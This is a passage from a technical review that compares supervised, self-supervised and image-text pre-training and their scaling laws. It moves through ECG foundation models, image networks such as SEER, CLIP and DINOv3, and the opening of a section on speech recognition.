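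The masked Transformers' mean drops from 0.466 to 0.350 without a single value of 1.628, which comes from PTB-XL's waveform shapes, where loss didn't fall steadily with size. The self-supervised advantage is also less consistent than the researchers say. Self-supervised networks had a higher κ than supervised networks of the same design in 17 of 22 cases. Contrastive ResNets had a lower κ than supervised ones on three PTB-XL tasks, but on two of these, both diagnostic, their loss was lower at every amount of data.

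The different ID losses cause a more basic problem. The ID exponent is the denominator of κ, so the steep early fall in the supervised networks' ID loss keeps their κ small even when their OOD loss improves fairly quickly. A low κ can therefore mean that the six labels were easy to learn, rather than that the network learned little of use elsewhere. The OOD losses in the table don't have this problem, so they are better evidence for the advantage of self-supervised pre-training on distant tasks.

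### Larger models or more recordings

The exponents also determine how to divide a growing compute budget. If compute C is proportional to N × D, minimising the additive law gives

$$N^* \propto C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}, \qquad D^* \propto C^{\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

where N* and D* are the best number of parameters and of recordings. It may seem odd that the exponent for data appears in the formula for model size. The reason is that a high data exponent makes the data term shrink quickly, so a modest increase in data is enough and the rest of the compute can go to parameters.

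On CPSC2018, the best amount of data grows with compute to the power of 0.90 for supervised Transformers and 0.79 for supervised ResNets. With ten times the compute, a developer should train the supervised Transformer on about 8 times the recordings and give it 1.3 times the parameters. For masked Transformers, the exponent for model size is 0.73, so most of the extra compute should go to a larger model, with 5.4 times the parameters and 1.9 times the recordings. For sex and mortality prediction, the best supervised Transformer had fewer than 100,000 parameters.

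This calculation assumes that a network needs the same number of passes through its data regardless of its size or the amount of data. Li and colleagues say that this was approximately true of their runs. If larger networks needed fewer passes, the best division would shift towards parameters.

Li, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Training and Scaling Compute-Optimal Physiological Waveform Foundation Models*, reach the opposite recommendation for masked pre-training. They trained over a hundred networks, of 20 million to 2.1 billion parameters, to reconstruct hidden pieces of hour-long recordings from intensive care, and then trained linear probes on eight clinical tasks. They fitted

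$$R = \left[\,2 + \frac{P^{g}}{A\,N^{-a} + B\,D^{-b}}\right]^{-1}$$

where R is one minus the area under the ROC curve (AUC), P is the number of labelled patients, and D is the number of hours of recording that the network processes. With no labelled patients the fraction is zero and R is one half, the same as chance. The fitted powers are 0.513 for parameters, 0.050 for hours and 0.296 for patients. With ten times the compute, the best plan is 8.2 times the hours and only 1.2 times the parameters.

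Much of the disagreement may come from how the two papers define D. Li and colleagues count different recordings, so raising D means finding new patients. Li, Peng and colleagues count every hour each time the network processes it. Their collection has about 398,000 hours, and their longest pre-training covered 36.3 million, or about 91 passes. Repeated hours probably teach a network less than new ones, which would lower the exponent for hours and raise the number of hours the formula recommends. The first paper's recommendation is therefore about collecting data, and the second's is about how long to train on it. The papers also use different error measures and signals.

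The intensive-care law predicted results for the 2.1-billion-parameter network, which the researchers had left out of the fit, with an average error of 0.9 percentage points. It also predicts that, for a 720-million-parameter network, extending pre-training from 120,000 to 36.3 million hours would cut by 61% the number of labelled patients needed to reach a given error. The test patients were new to the network, but they came from the same hospital database as the pre-training data, so only the task differed from pre-training.

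### From six labels to 927

Six labels give a supervised network little to learn from, and richer labels might remove its disadvantage. Li and colleagues tested this on MIMIC-IV, using 160,000 recordings and 927 diagnostic codes for diseases of the circulatory system. They began training with the 92 most frequent codes, then added others at random until they were using 30%, 50% or all of the codes. In another series, they started with the nine rarest codes. They measured ID loss on the starting codes and OOD loss on CPSC2018.

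Adding labels consistently improved ID performance, whether the codes were frequent or rare. OOD performance varied widely depending on which codes the researchers added. With all 927 codes, supervised ResNets did about as well on CPSC2018 as contrastive ones, but supervised Transformers did worse than those pre-trained with masking and didn't reliably improve with size.

This is weak evidence about whether finer labels improve transfer. The codes describe a patient's illnesses, not the recording. The most common, high blood pressure, applies to 23% of the recordings and often leaves no clear trace in an ECG. So the additional codes don't subdivide the original categories the way breeds subdivide dogs. Mixed results would be expected from the earlier finding that finer image labels help only if they form a meaningful hierarchy and suit the new task. The experiment also used less than a tenth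 as many recordings as CODE contains, so it can't show what 927 labels would do at the scale where the six-label ResNets overtook the contrastive ones.

### Differences besides the labels

The main experiment isolates the effect of self-supervision less cleanly than its design suggests, because the self-supervised ResNets used contrastive learning while the self-supervised Transformers used masked prediction. Comparing the two therefore changes both the architecture and the pre-training objective, and the figure of 288 times the parameters reflects both changes. Separating their effects would require a ResNet pre-trained with masked prediction and a Transformer pre-trained with contrastive learning.

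The contrastive ResNets also had a projector during pre-training, which the supervised ResNets lacked. A projector made supervised image networks transfer better under linear probes, so its absence may explain some of the supervised ResNets' weakness on distant tasks. Fine-tuning would probably reduce that weakness, but Li and colleagues used only linear probes in the scaling experiments, to avoid tuning the training settings separately for every large network.

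Linear probes may underrate the masked Transformers as well. *Benchmarking ECG FMs* (Al-Masud, Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff, 2025) tested frozen networks with a linear classifier and with a small attention layer that learns which moments of the recording to use. For a self-supervised network that learns to predict the signal moment by moment, the AUC on one set of diagnoses rose from 0.854 with the linear classifier to 0.894 with the attention layer. For a network trained on labels, it only rose from 0.923 to 0.924. Masked prediction also trains features for individual moments, so the masked Transformers could also gain from an attention layer.

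Sex prediction may favour contrastive learning for a reason unrelated to labels. The contrastive ResNet has to match segments from the same patient, and sex is a useful clue because it doesn't change between them. The objective also treats separate recordings of the same patient as matches if they occur in one batch, but this will seldom happen with 1.6 million patients and batches of 128. Matching can't be the whole explanation, because masked Transformers, which aren't trained to match patients, also predicted sex better than supervised Transformers at most amounts of data.

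The masked Transformers had a different advantage. Their catalogue of heartbeat shapes came from MIMIC-IV, which is also the source of the sex, intensive-care and mortality tasks. *Reading Your Heart* describes building the catalogue from a tenth of that database's 800,035 recordings, without labels. The effect on those three tasks is probably small, but the catalogue matters for the comparison when pre-training data is scarce, because a masked Transformer pre-trained on 16 patients from CODE had still benefited indirectly from tens of thousands of other recordings.

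Li and colleagues tested each network every 3,000 training steps and reported its best result from as many as 500 checkpoints. Choosing the best of many noisy results makes all the losses look somewhat better than a developer could expect. It probably helps the supervised networks most, since supervised image networks often transfer best partway through training and then get worse. The self-supervised lead on distant tasks is more convincing because it appeared despite this probable advantage.

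### Rankings of published models

Li and colleagues also fine-tuned eight published ECG models and compared them with networks trained from scratch. ECG-FM, a self-supervised Transformer with 91 million parameters, had the highest mean AUC, at 0.882. ECGFounder, a convolutional network trained on more than 10 million recordings to predict 150 labels, came second with 0.866. The best network trained from scratch reached 0.812.

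The scores by task fit the pattern in the controlled experiment. ECGFounder scored higher on PTB-XL (0.925 against 0.913) and the two models were level on CPSC2018, while ECG-FM scored higher on structural heart disease (0.819 against 0.793), sex, intensive care and mortality. But according to Al-Masud and colleagues, ECG-FM's pre-training data included recordings from three of the comparison's four data sources (CPSC2018, PTB-XL and MIMIC-IV), so only EchoNext was new to it.

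Size doesn't explain the ranking well. HuBERT-ECG, another self-supervised Transformer, has slightly more parameters than ECG-FM and was pre-trained on six times as many recordings, but it scored only 0.839. Li and colleagues attribute this to its sensitivity to the fine-tuning settings. Such settings may also explain why Al-Masud and colleagues, who fine-tuned eight models on 26 tasks, ranked ECG-FM last on EchoNext, with an AUC of 0.772. In their tests, ECG-FM and HuBERT-ECG failed to train on some settings. The labels also differed between the two studies, as Al-Masud and colleagues predicted eleven ultrasound findings, whereas Li and colleagues predicted a single yes-or-no label.

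ECG-CPC, a self-supervised state-space model with only 3.8 million parameters, performed best overall in the 26-task benchmark and ranked first in five of seven task groups. A state-space model keeps a compact running summary of the signal as it processes it. *BenchECG and xECG* (2025) offers another standard set of tests, and Li and colleagues cite both benchmarks as evidence that small ECG models can match much larger ones.

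ECG-CPC and ECGFounder pre-trained on the same database of 10.7 million recordings, one without labels and the other with them. Al-Masud and colleagues also trained similar designs from scratch, which helps to separate the effect of pre-training from that of the design. These are AUCs, after fine-tuning for the pre-trained models:

| Task | Convolutional, from scratch | ECGFounder (labels) | State-space, from scratch | ECG-CPC (self-supervised) |
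|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses (Georgia dataset) | 0.884 | 0.920 | 0.903 | 0.913 |
| Ultrasound findings (EchoNext) | 0.803 | 0.817 | 0.819 | 0.831 |
| Clinical deterioration | 0.731 | 0.717 | 0.756 | 0.764 |
| Sex | 0.869 | 0.913 | 0.919 | 0.933 |

ECG-CPC beat ECGFounder on the three tasks far from diagnosis. On two of them, ultrasound findings and sex, ECG-CPC's state-space network was already slightly ahead of ECGFounder without any pre-training, so most of its lead on those two seems to come from its architecture. Supervised pre-training improved ECGFounder's convolutional network by 0.014 on ultrasound findings and 0.044 on sex, while self-supervised pre-training improved the state-space network by 0.012 and 0.014, but the convolutional network had more room to improve. Supervised pre-training made the convolutional network worse at predicting deterioration.

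Al-Masud and Strodthoff (2026), in *Pretraining Strategies and Scaling for ECG Foundation Models*, followed up with a controlled comparison of five self-supervised objectives on up to 11 million recordings. The state-space design matched or outperformed a Transformer and a convolutional network under all five objectives, so comparing only ResNets and Transformers may leave out the best design. For most objectives, more data kept improving performance up to the full 11 million recordings.

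The best objective was contrastive predictive coding, which trains a network to pick out the true continuation of a recording from other moments of the same recording. Because all the candidates come from one patient, knowing the patient's sex doesn't help with this task. Yet networks trained this way did particularly well at predicting patient characteristics. This is further evidence that learning good features for predicting them doesn't require matching patients. Networks with a lower pre-training loss also tended to have a lower error on new tasks, most clearly for this objective and two others. Al-Masud and Strodthoff didn't pre-train any networks on labels, so their comparison doesn't show whether labels or self-supervision work better.

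### When labels for the new task are scarce

Nolin-Lapalme, Sowa and colleagues (2026) compared supervised and self-supervised training directly in *Foundation models for electrocardiogram interpretation*, using over a million recordings from the Montreal Heart Institute. They trained one network on 77 diagnoses, and pre-trained another without labels before fine-tuning it on the same diagnoses. The two networks were practically equal at those diagnoses. On patients from the same hospital, the supervised network had an AUC of 0.992 and the self-supervised one had 0.990. At seven other health centres, both had an AUC of 0.983.

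On new tasks, the self-supervised network's lead was largest where labels were scarcest. With about 538,000 recordings for fine-tuning, it led by 0.008 at detecting a weakly pumping heart. With 334 recordings, it led by 0.081 (0.931 against 0.850) at distinguishing two genetic types of long QT syndrome, an inherited rhythm disorder. The long QT test had only 127 recordings, and the researchers didn't correct for the number of comparisons they made.

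Li and colleagues object that the self-supervised network had 90 million parameters and the supervised one only 1.5 million. The self-supervised network had also pre-trained on about 900,000 additional recordings. But when Nolin-Lapalme and colleagues trained both designs from scratch to detect a weakly pumping heart, the smaller one did better, with an AUC of 0.909 compared with 0.839. Size may still have helped the larger network make use of its pre-training.

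Supervised pre-training can also reduce the need for labels, mainly on tasks similar to the pre-training task. Li and colleagues fine-tuned their supervised Transformers on six tasks and found that pre-training reduced the need for labels on all of them. They estimated the effective data transferred, which is the number of additional labelled recordings a network trained from scratch would have needed to perform as well. This quantity grew as the 1.78 power of the amount of fine-tuning data on CPSC2018, but only as the 0.42 power on EchoNext.

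Pre-training saved fewer labels for larger networks than for smaller ones, unlike in the language experiments of Hernandez and colleagues. This fits the early flattening of the supervised networks' ID loss, since parameters that don't improve pre-training have little to transfer. Powers above 1 can't hold indefinitely, because pre-training would then be worth proportionally more to developers who already had more labels. Li and colleagues fitted the powers to points drawn at random from smoothed curves, so the difference between near and distant tasks is more reliable than the exact powers.

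Small differences between published ECG scores need similar caution. *MS-ECG-FM* (2026) reports an error in the files that most earlier work used for PTB-XL's 23 diagnostic subclasses. Three labels were ordered differently in the training and test files, so the scoring program compared predictions for one condition with the answers for another. Correcting the order raised the scores of every model the researchers retested.

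## Self-supervised, supervised and image-text pre-training on images

Published image networks are even harder to compare than published heart models, because developers usually change the data along with the objective. A standard supervised network learns from the 1.3 million labelled photographs in ImageNet. CLIP learned from 400 million captioned pictures, and the largest self-supervised networks have learned from more than a billion pictures without text. If CLIP recognises sketches better than an ImageNet classifier, the cause could be the captions, the pictures or the size of the network. Studies that try to separate these causes tend to find that the choice of pictures matters more than the objective, although the objective clearly affects performance on some tasks.

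### Early self-supervised tasks

Goyal, Mahajan and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling and Benchmarking Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning*, tested two early self-supervised tasks on 1 million to 100 million Flickr photographs. In the first, called Jigsaw, they cut each picture into nine patches, shuffled them into one of a fixed list of orders, and trained the network to predict which order they had used. In the second, they trained the network to predict a picture's colours from a grey version.

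More images improved transfer on both tasks, but Jigsaw's gains were logarithmic, so going from 10 million to 100 million images helped about as much as going from 1 million to 10 million. Making the puzzle harder also helped. Increasing the number of possible orders from 100 to 10,000 raised the score on an object classification test by 5 points for ResNet-50 and by 1.9 for AlexNet, an older and weaker network. Goyal and colleagues concluded that the tasks were too easy to make full use of large datasets. The six heart labels had the same problem, so a lack of human labels doesn't by itself prevent early saturation.

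The self-supervised networks did better than networks pre-trained with supervision on ImageNet at estimating which way surfaces face and at navigating through buildings. They matched them on one object detection test but were clearly worse at image classification with frozen features.

The source of the pictures also had a large effect. Pre-training on 14 million ImageNet pictures (without their labels) worked as well for classifying objects as pre-training on 100 million from Flickr. For classifying scenes, 1 million Flickr pictures worked as well as the 14 million from ImageNet. ImageNet pictures usually show a single object, while Flickr pictures more often show whole scenes.

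### Separating objective, data and size in SEER

Three years later, *Vision Models Are More Robust And Fair When Pretrained On Uncurated Images* (Goyal, Duval and colleagues, 2022) introduced SEER, a family of self-supervised convolutional networks with up to 10 billion parameters. The networks were pre-trained on a billion public Instagram pictures, chosen at random without filtering. The objective, SwAV, sorts pictures into thousands of clusters that the network learns during training. The network has to use one altered copy of a picture to predict the cluster assignment of another.

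The researchers fine-tuned each network on ImageNet and then tested it on other pictures of the same categories. ImageNet-A contains natural photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, ImageNet-R contains renditions such as paintings, and ObjectNet shows household objects from unusual angles. These are accuracies in percent:

| Pre-training | Parameters | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
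|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, ImageNet | 693 million | 82.1 | 21.6 | 41.0 | 27.7 | 44.1 |
| SwAV, ImageNet | 693 million | 82.9 | 28.0 | 42.8 | 32.0 | 44.7 |
| SwAV, Instagram | 693 million | 84.5 | 43.6 | 51.0 | 40.2 | 54.3 |
| SwAV, Instagram | 10 billion | 85.8 | 52.7 | 56.1 | 45.6 | 60.2 |

Each row changes one thing from the row above, so the total gain is the sum of three parts. On ImageNet-A, the self-supervised objective added 6.4 points, the Instagram pictures 15.6 and the larger network 9.1. On ObjectNet, the objective added only 0.6 of the 16.1 points. Across the four shifted test sets, between 4% and 24% of the gain came from the objective and roughly half from the Instagram pictures.

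This split is only approximate. No supervised network was trained on the Instagram pictures, so supervised training might have gained more or less than SwAV from the extra data. The choice of self-supervised method and architecture also matters a great deal. A 250-million-parameter network pre-trained with BYOL on ImageNet alone scored 43.0% on ImageNet-A, almost as high as the 693-million-parameter SEER network. A different SwAV network, with 585 million parameters and pre-trained on the same ImageNet pictures, scored 26.5%.

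Goyal and colleagues describe the effect of model size as log-linear, meaning that each tenfold increase in parameters adds about the same number of percentage points. Accuracy on ImageNet-A rose from 19.6% at 40 million parameters to 52.7% at 10 billion, or about 14 points per tenfold increase. The last step, from 693 million to 10 billion, added about 8 points per tenfold increase, so the gains on this test may be slowing.

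Pre-training SwAV on Instagram pictures instead of ImageNet raised accuracy on Places205, a scene dataset, but lowered it on ImageNet. In linear probes of the 693-million-parameter network, ImageNet accuracy was 80.6% after supervised pre-training, 78.4% after SwAV on ImageNet and 76.0% after SwAV on Instagram. On Places205 the order reversed, with accuracies of 56.0%, 60.1% and 61.9% respectively. The supervised network had an advantage on ImageNet because it had already trained on that dataset's labels.

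One test used photographs of household objects from 54 countries. Accuracy for the poorest homes rose from 48.3% with the supervised network to 59.5% with the SEER network of the same size, and for the richest from 77.9% to 86.0%. Increasing SEER to 10 billion parameters added less than one percentage point in either group. Goyal and colleagues attribute the improvement over the supervised network to the variety of the Instagram pictures, which came from 192 countries, while ImageNet's are mostly Western. They didn't run SwAV on ImageNet for this test, so the self-supervised objective may also have contributed.

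### Where CLIP's robustness comes from

CLIP raised the same question about objective and data. It had unusually high effective robustness, meaning that it was more accurate on unfamiliar pictures than its accuracy on familiar ones would predict. But it differed from ordinary ImageNet classifiers in its use of captions, its contrastive loss, and the number and variety of its training pictures. In 2022, Fang and colleagues tested these possible causes and found that the variety of the pictures was the main one.

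Separating the effect of captions on robustness from the effect of the pictures requires a dataset that has both captions and labels. Fang and colleagues made one by recovering the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet pictures. Researchers can use it to train a network with CLIP's method on the same kind of pictures that ordinary classifiers learn from. If captions made CLIP robust, such a network should be unusually robust too.

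Their finding means that CLIP's lead over an ImageNet classifier on sketches or odd poses is weak evidence for image-text pre-training as an objective. The same caution applies to comparisons between SEER and a supervised ImageNet network. Captions are still useful because they let a network learn about categories from web pictures that nobody has labelled. An objective can also be valuable because it raises accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar pictures together, even if effective robustness stays the same.

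In *The Role of Pre-training Data in Transfer Learning*, Entezari, Wortsman and colleagues used the captioned ImageNet pictures to study transfer instead of robustness. They trained over 4,000 networks, mostly ResNet-50s, and fine-tuned them on new tasks with from one example per class to the full set of labels.

Their cleanest test of the training objective used all of ImageNet with captions such as "a photo of a goldfinch". These captions contain the same information as the labels, so the supervised network and the CLIP-style network differed mainly in their loss. The supervised network transferred better on five of six tasks, and the CLIP-style network did better on the sixth, CIFAR-100. With the original Flickr captions, the CLIP-style network did much worse, although part of that drop must come from training on fewer than half as many pictures.

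Entezari and colleagues also compared CLIP's objective with SimCLR, a contrastive method that uses no text, by training both networks on the same 2.7 million images. SimCLR transferred better when the new task had few labels, especially on textures and everyday objects, but the gap was small with many labels. Santurkar and colleagues had earlier found that captions help when the dataset is large and the captions are descriptive. Entezari and colleagues suspect the results differ because they retrained the whole network, while Santurkar and colleagues trained only a linear classifier. The datasets in the newer study were also small for image-text pre-training.

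The source of the pre-training images mattered most when labels were scarce. Images from Reddit, where cats and dogs are common subjects, worked best for recognising pet breeds. Stock photographs, whose captions often contain words like "pattern" and "texture", worked best for recognising textures. Images from Wikipedia, many of them of places, usually did worst. These differences shrank when all the labels were used. Average accuracy across nine tasks was 82.4% with the best of six sources for each task, 79.5% with the worst, and 65.7% when training from scratch.

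A larger pre-training set could make up for missing labels on some tasks but not on others. On CIFAR-100, CLIP-style pre-training on 15 times as many images from the web beat supervised pre-training on ImageNet. On textures and two sets of varied objects, CLIP-style pre-training needed about 2,000 times as many images to match supervised pre-training. Even two billion web images weren't enough for Caltech-101 or for pet breeds, many of which are ImageNet categories. The network trained on two billion images was a Vision Transformer, not a ResNet-50, so the 2,000-fold difference partly reflects the change of architecture.

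### Five kinds of distribution shift

These transfer tests provide labels for the new pictures. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Distribution Shift Robustness From the Perspective of Pre-Training*, instead fine-tuned networks on one set of conditions and tested them on another. They trained 1,330 models on five datasets:

- **Waterbirds** is a bird classification task in which the background is misleading. In the training pictures, nearly all land birds appear on land and nearly all water birds on water. The score is the accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background.
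- **FMoW** consists of satellite images labelled by land use, with few from Africa. The score is the accuracy on the worst region.
- **Camelyon** consists of tissue slides, some of which contain tumours. The test slides come from a new hospital.
- **iWildCam** consists of animals photographed by automatic cameras, and the test pictures come from new cameras. The score, macro F1, gives every species equal weight.
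- **DomainNet** shows the same kinds of object in six styles, such as photographs, paintings and clip art. The test style is absent from fine-tuning.

The table compares one Vision Transformer design after four kinds of pre-training. MoCo is a contrastive method, and MAE uses masked prediction. Both learned from standard ImageNet without its labels. All scores are in percent:

| Dataset | MoCo | MAE | Labels, ImageNet | Labels, ImageNet-21K |
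|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 84.7 | 81.7 | 76.3 | 88.5 |
| FMoW | 36.2 | 39.1 | 34.5 | 37.9 |
| Camelyon | 89.9 | 93.7 | 90.1 | 93.9 |
| iWildCam | 34.0 | 28.4 | 38.9 | 39.0 |
| DomainNet | 47.5 | 43.6 | 47.7 | 47.4 |

When pre-trained on the same images, self-supervised models did better on Waterbirds and FMoW, while supervised models did better on iWildCam. MAE was excellent on satellite images and tissue slides but poor on objects. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the content of the images. A satellite image has no dominant object, so a network has to use detail from the whole image, and reconstructing patches encourages this. Recognising an animal against a new background depends more on knowing what belongs to the animal, and category labels teach this directly.

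The best-scoring network on Waterbirds had supervised pre-training on the much larger ImageNet-21K. The gain could come from the additional images, the finer labels or both. The comparison includes no self-supervised network pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, so it doesn't show that supervised pre-training is better at that scale.

Whether self-supervised or supervised pre-training transfers better can depend on the architecture. MoCo beat supervised pre-training on all five datasets when the model was a ResNet-50 instead of the Transformer and the pre-training data was standard ImageNet. Moving from standard ImageNet to ImageNet-21K raised the supervised ResNet's score by about 9 points on both iWildCam and DomainNet but hardly changed the Transformer's.

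The fine-tuning method can also remove the advantage of self-supervised pre-training. On Waterbirds, MoCo's 8-point lead over supervised pre-training disappeared when the models were fine-tuned with an algorithm that gives more weight to whichever group of images has the highest loss. The Transformers pre-trained on standard ImageNet then all scored about 87%, while the one pre-trained on ImageNet-21K reached 92.6%. Self-supervision is therefore most useful when developers don't know which background is misleading, because if they do know, they can correct for it during fine-tuning.

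### A hundred published networks

In *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Calibration*, Naganuma, Hataya and colleagues (2023) compared far more networks, but with less control over how they differed. They took 100 published networks with 3 million to 600 million parameters, nearly all pre-trained on some version of ImageNet. They fine-tuned each network on images from several styles or sources and tested it on images from a style or source they had left out.

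OOD error fell almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of parameters, and larger pre-training sets lowered it further. The choice of network mattered much more than the fine-tuning algorithm. On OfficeHome, a dataset of office and household objects in four styles, the best specialised algorithm raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 62.7% to 64.7%. A large Vision Transformer pre-trained on ImageNet-21K reached 87.4% with ordinary fine-tuning.

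Supervised Transformers trained with strong data augmentation did better than self-supervised ones trained with MAE or DINO, a predecessor of the DINO methods discussed below. This agrees with Liu and colleagues' result for objects, since most of these tests also require classifying objects in a new style. The comparison is weaker evidence about the objectives in general, because the published networks also differ in their training recipes.

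Architecture and training recipe also affected transfer. EfficientNets, designed by automated search to maximise ImageNet accuracy, transferred less well than that accuracy would predict. Three newer training recipes for ResNets raised ImageNet accuracy but often lowered OOD accuracy after fine-tuning, while a fourth improved both. On ImageNet-A and similar tests, the same networks followed the usual trend. The SEER results on those tests are therefore incomplete evidence of how well the SEER networks would handle a new task under changed conditions.

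The larger networks' confidence also matched their accuracy better on OOD images. Confident mistakes raise cross-entropy the most, so OOD loss probably fell along with OOD error, although Naganuma and colleagues report accuracy and calibration instead of loss. They left CLIP out of their main results because its training images from the web may include sketches like those in DomainNet, which would make the test partly in-distribution. In a separate comparison, CLIP networks' OOD accuracy was in line with that of the other networks.

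### The same two billion pictures, with and without captions

The best controlled evidence at larger scale comes from Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*. They trained self-supervised and CLIP networks of the same sizes on the same two billion web images, using the captions only for CLIP. Their main self-supervised method was DINOv2, which trains a network to match the output of a slowly updated copy of itself on another view of the same image. They also used MAE.

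The main test was answering questions about images. The researchers froze each image network, connected it to a language model with 8 billion parameters, and fine-tuned the language model and the connection. The table gives average scores on 16 benchmarks:

| Parameters | DINOv2 method | MAE | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 49.0 | 49.2 | 52.3 |
| 2 billion | 50.8 | 50.6 | 53.0 |
| 3 billion | 51.7 | 50.9 | 53.2 |
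| 5 billion | 52.8 | 51.5 | 52.5 |
| 7 billion | 53.9 | | 53.0 |

Doubling the parameters added about 1.7 points on average with the DINOv2 method, 1.0 with MAE and 0.2 with CLIP. CLIP was clearly better at a billion parameters, but the DINOv2 method overtook it at 5 billion. Most of the change came from questions about text and charts, where CLIP's lead shrank from 13 points to 4. On questions about spatial and visual detail, the self-supervised lead grew from 1 point to 6.

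CLIP's flat curve may partly reflect a shortage of data. Each network in the table saw two billion pictures, and in the additive law extra parameters help little once the data term dominates. The 7-billion-parameter self-supervised network kept its lead over a CLIP network of the same size when both saw other amounts of data. But image-text pre-training can also reach high scores with a smaller network and more data. SigLIP, a CLIP-style network with about 400 million parameters, scored 55.4 after seeing 45 billion image-text pairs. The self-supervised network, which has about 17 times as many parameters, scored 55.2 after seeing 8 billion pictures, less than a fifth as many. SigLIP's successor reached 56.3 at the same image size.

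Changing the pictures had a larger effect than adding captions. Fan and colleagues used a small vision-language model to select the 1.3% of pictures that showed charts, tables or documents. They then trained a self-supervised network with 2 billion parameters on this subset, repeating it until the network had again seen two billion pictures. Its score on text and chart questions rose from 26.8 to 40.4, compared with 36.1 for a CLIP network of the same size trained on all the pictures. Its average score rose from 50.8 to 53.7, compared with CLIP's 53.0.

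This supports the view that training objectives are credited with gains that come from the data. But language supervision still influenced the choice of pictures, because the model that selected them had learned from text. The experiment also didn't include a CLIP network trained on the selected pictures, and such a network might have improved as well.

Self-supervised networks also needed varied pictures to benefit from size. When the researchers pre-trained on ImageNet alone, networks with 1, 2 and 3 billion parameters scored 46.4, 46.0 and 46.4. Transfer can therefore stop improving with size in self-supervised image networks, as it can in Abnar and colleagues' supervised ones.

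More training did not improve every kind of transfer either. As the 7-billion-parameter network trained on more images, from 2 billion to 8 billion, its linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet rose from 86.0% to 86.5%. But its score for segmentation (assigning a category to every pixel) fell from 49.1 to 42.1, and its depth-estimation error rose by 29%. Depth error rose by only 11% with a probe that used four layers instead of one, so some of the lost information was probably still present in earlier layers.

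### Detail within a picture

In long training runs with networks of more than about 300 million parameters, the features of individual patches tended to deteriorate even while classification improved. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) set out to fix this loss of detail in *DINOv3*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter network without labels on a curated collection, which *UltraBench 2* (2026) describes as 1.689 billion public Instagram pictures.

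Their remedy, Gram anchoring, uses the similarities between all pairs of patches in an image. Early in training, two patches of the same dog have similar features, while a patch of grass has different ones. Later these similarities become noisy. The researchers therefore saved an early checkpoint and added a loss that keeps the current network's patch similarities close to the checkpoint's, while still letting the features change. In one comparison, this raised the segmentation score from 50.3 to 55.7 and lowered ImageNet accuracy by only 0.2 points.

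Siméoni and colleagues then compared frozen networks on tasks that require detail within a picture. In the last column, the network has to find the same point on an object in photographs from different angles:

| Network | Pre-training | Segmentation (ADE20k, higher is better) | Depth error (NYUv2, lower is better) | Matching points (NAVI, higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | Self-supervised | 55.9 | 0.309 | 64.4 |
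| DINOv2 | Self-supervised | 49.5 | 0.372 | 60.1 |
| Fan and colleagues' largest network | Self-supervised | 42.7 | 0.466 | 55.0 |
| SigLIP 2 | Image-text | 42.7 | 0.494 | 49.4 |
| Perception Encoder (core) | Image-text | 38.9 | 0.590 | 39.9 |

DINOv3 scores far higher than both image-text networks, but self-supervision alone doesn't explain its lead. Fan and colleagues' network (third row) also has 7 billion parameters and used the DINOv2 method, yet it only ties with SigLIP 2 on segmentation. It trails DINOv3 by 13 points because of differences such as the choice of training images and Gram anchoring. DINOv2 also beats Fan and colleagues' network with about a seventh of the parameters, perhaps because DINOv2's developers chose its training images to resemble those in standard vision tests.

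The table probably underrates image-text pre-training too, because its scores are based on features from each network's last layer. *Perception Encoder* (2025), which introduced the network in the last row, reports that the network's best features for many tasks are in intermediate layers. A version trained further for spatial tasks, partly by imitating a segmentation model, scored 49.3 on segmentation, compared with 38.9 for the original. Some of that gain comes from the imitation, so we can't tell from it how much detail the network had learned from captions alone.

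With additional training for the task, the two approaches can score almost the same. On COCO, a standard object-detection test, *Perception Encoder* reports a score of 66.0, and Siméoni and colleagues report 66.1 with the DINOv3 network frozen. They also describe DINOv3 as comparable to CLIP's descendants on tasks that need one answer per image. However, its pre-training data included some ImageNet images, so ImageNet is not a fully independent test of it.

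Developers still treated DINOv3 as a strong general-purpose network in September 2026, when *UltraBench 2* used four of its smaller versions as baselines for ultrasound images.

### Choosing a kind of pre-training

A developer with no labels for a new classification task should usually start with an image-text network, because it can compare a picture with written descriptions of the categories. Perception Encoder averaged 86.6% this way across a group of ImageNet robustness tests. A purely self-supervised network can't compare pictures with text without further training. DINOv3 added this ability by training a text network to match the frozen image features, which again requires captioned pictures.

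With only a few labelled examples per class, the choice of pre-training depends first on what the pre-training images show. Supervised pre-training is a good choice if its classes include the new ones or similar ones, as ImageNet's do for pet breeds. If they don't, and only a few million pre-training images are available, contrastive self-supervision is safer. With thousands of labels and full fine-tuning, the kind of pre-training often matters less than having any, provided that the network will be used under conditions similar to those in the fine-tuning data. If conditions will change, Liu and colleagues recommend pre-training on as much labelled data as possible for object recognition, and using a method like MAE for images without a main object.

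Self-supervised networks whose training preserves patch features do better on tasks that depend on positions, surfaces or boundaries. For reading text in images, captions help at moderate sizes, but a developer who can collect enough pictures of documents may not need them.

Self-supervised pre-training benefits most from scale. When Fan and colleagues trained models on web images, CLIP did better at question answering up to 3 billion parameters, and the DINOv2 method did better from 5 billion. Few users could afford to run a network that large, but a smaller one may be enough. Siméoni and colleagues trained smaller networks to imitate DINOv3, and one with 300 million parameters came close to DINOv3 on a variety of tasks.

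## Speech and medical imaging

Transcribed speech is plentiful because the web holds hundreds of thousands of hours of recordings with text attached, while labelled medical images are scarce because a diagnosis usually takes a specialist's time. If supervised pre-training is inherently bad for transfer, it should do badly in both fields, but if the amount and breadth of the labels matter more, it should do well on speech and badly on medical images.

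Speech researchers usually report the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words in the correct transcript. Like accuracy, it doesn't measure how confident the network was.

### Unlabelled audio from the target source

wav2vec 2.0 is a self-supervised method that hides short stretches of a recording. The network has to pick out the true content of each hidden moment from 100 other moments of the same recording. Developers then fine-tune it on transcribed speech. Hsu, Sriram and colleagues (2021), in *Robust wav2vec 2.0*, tested what happens when the unlabelled audio, the transcribed audio and the test audio come from different sources, such as audiobooks, TED talks and telephone calls.

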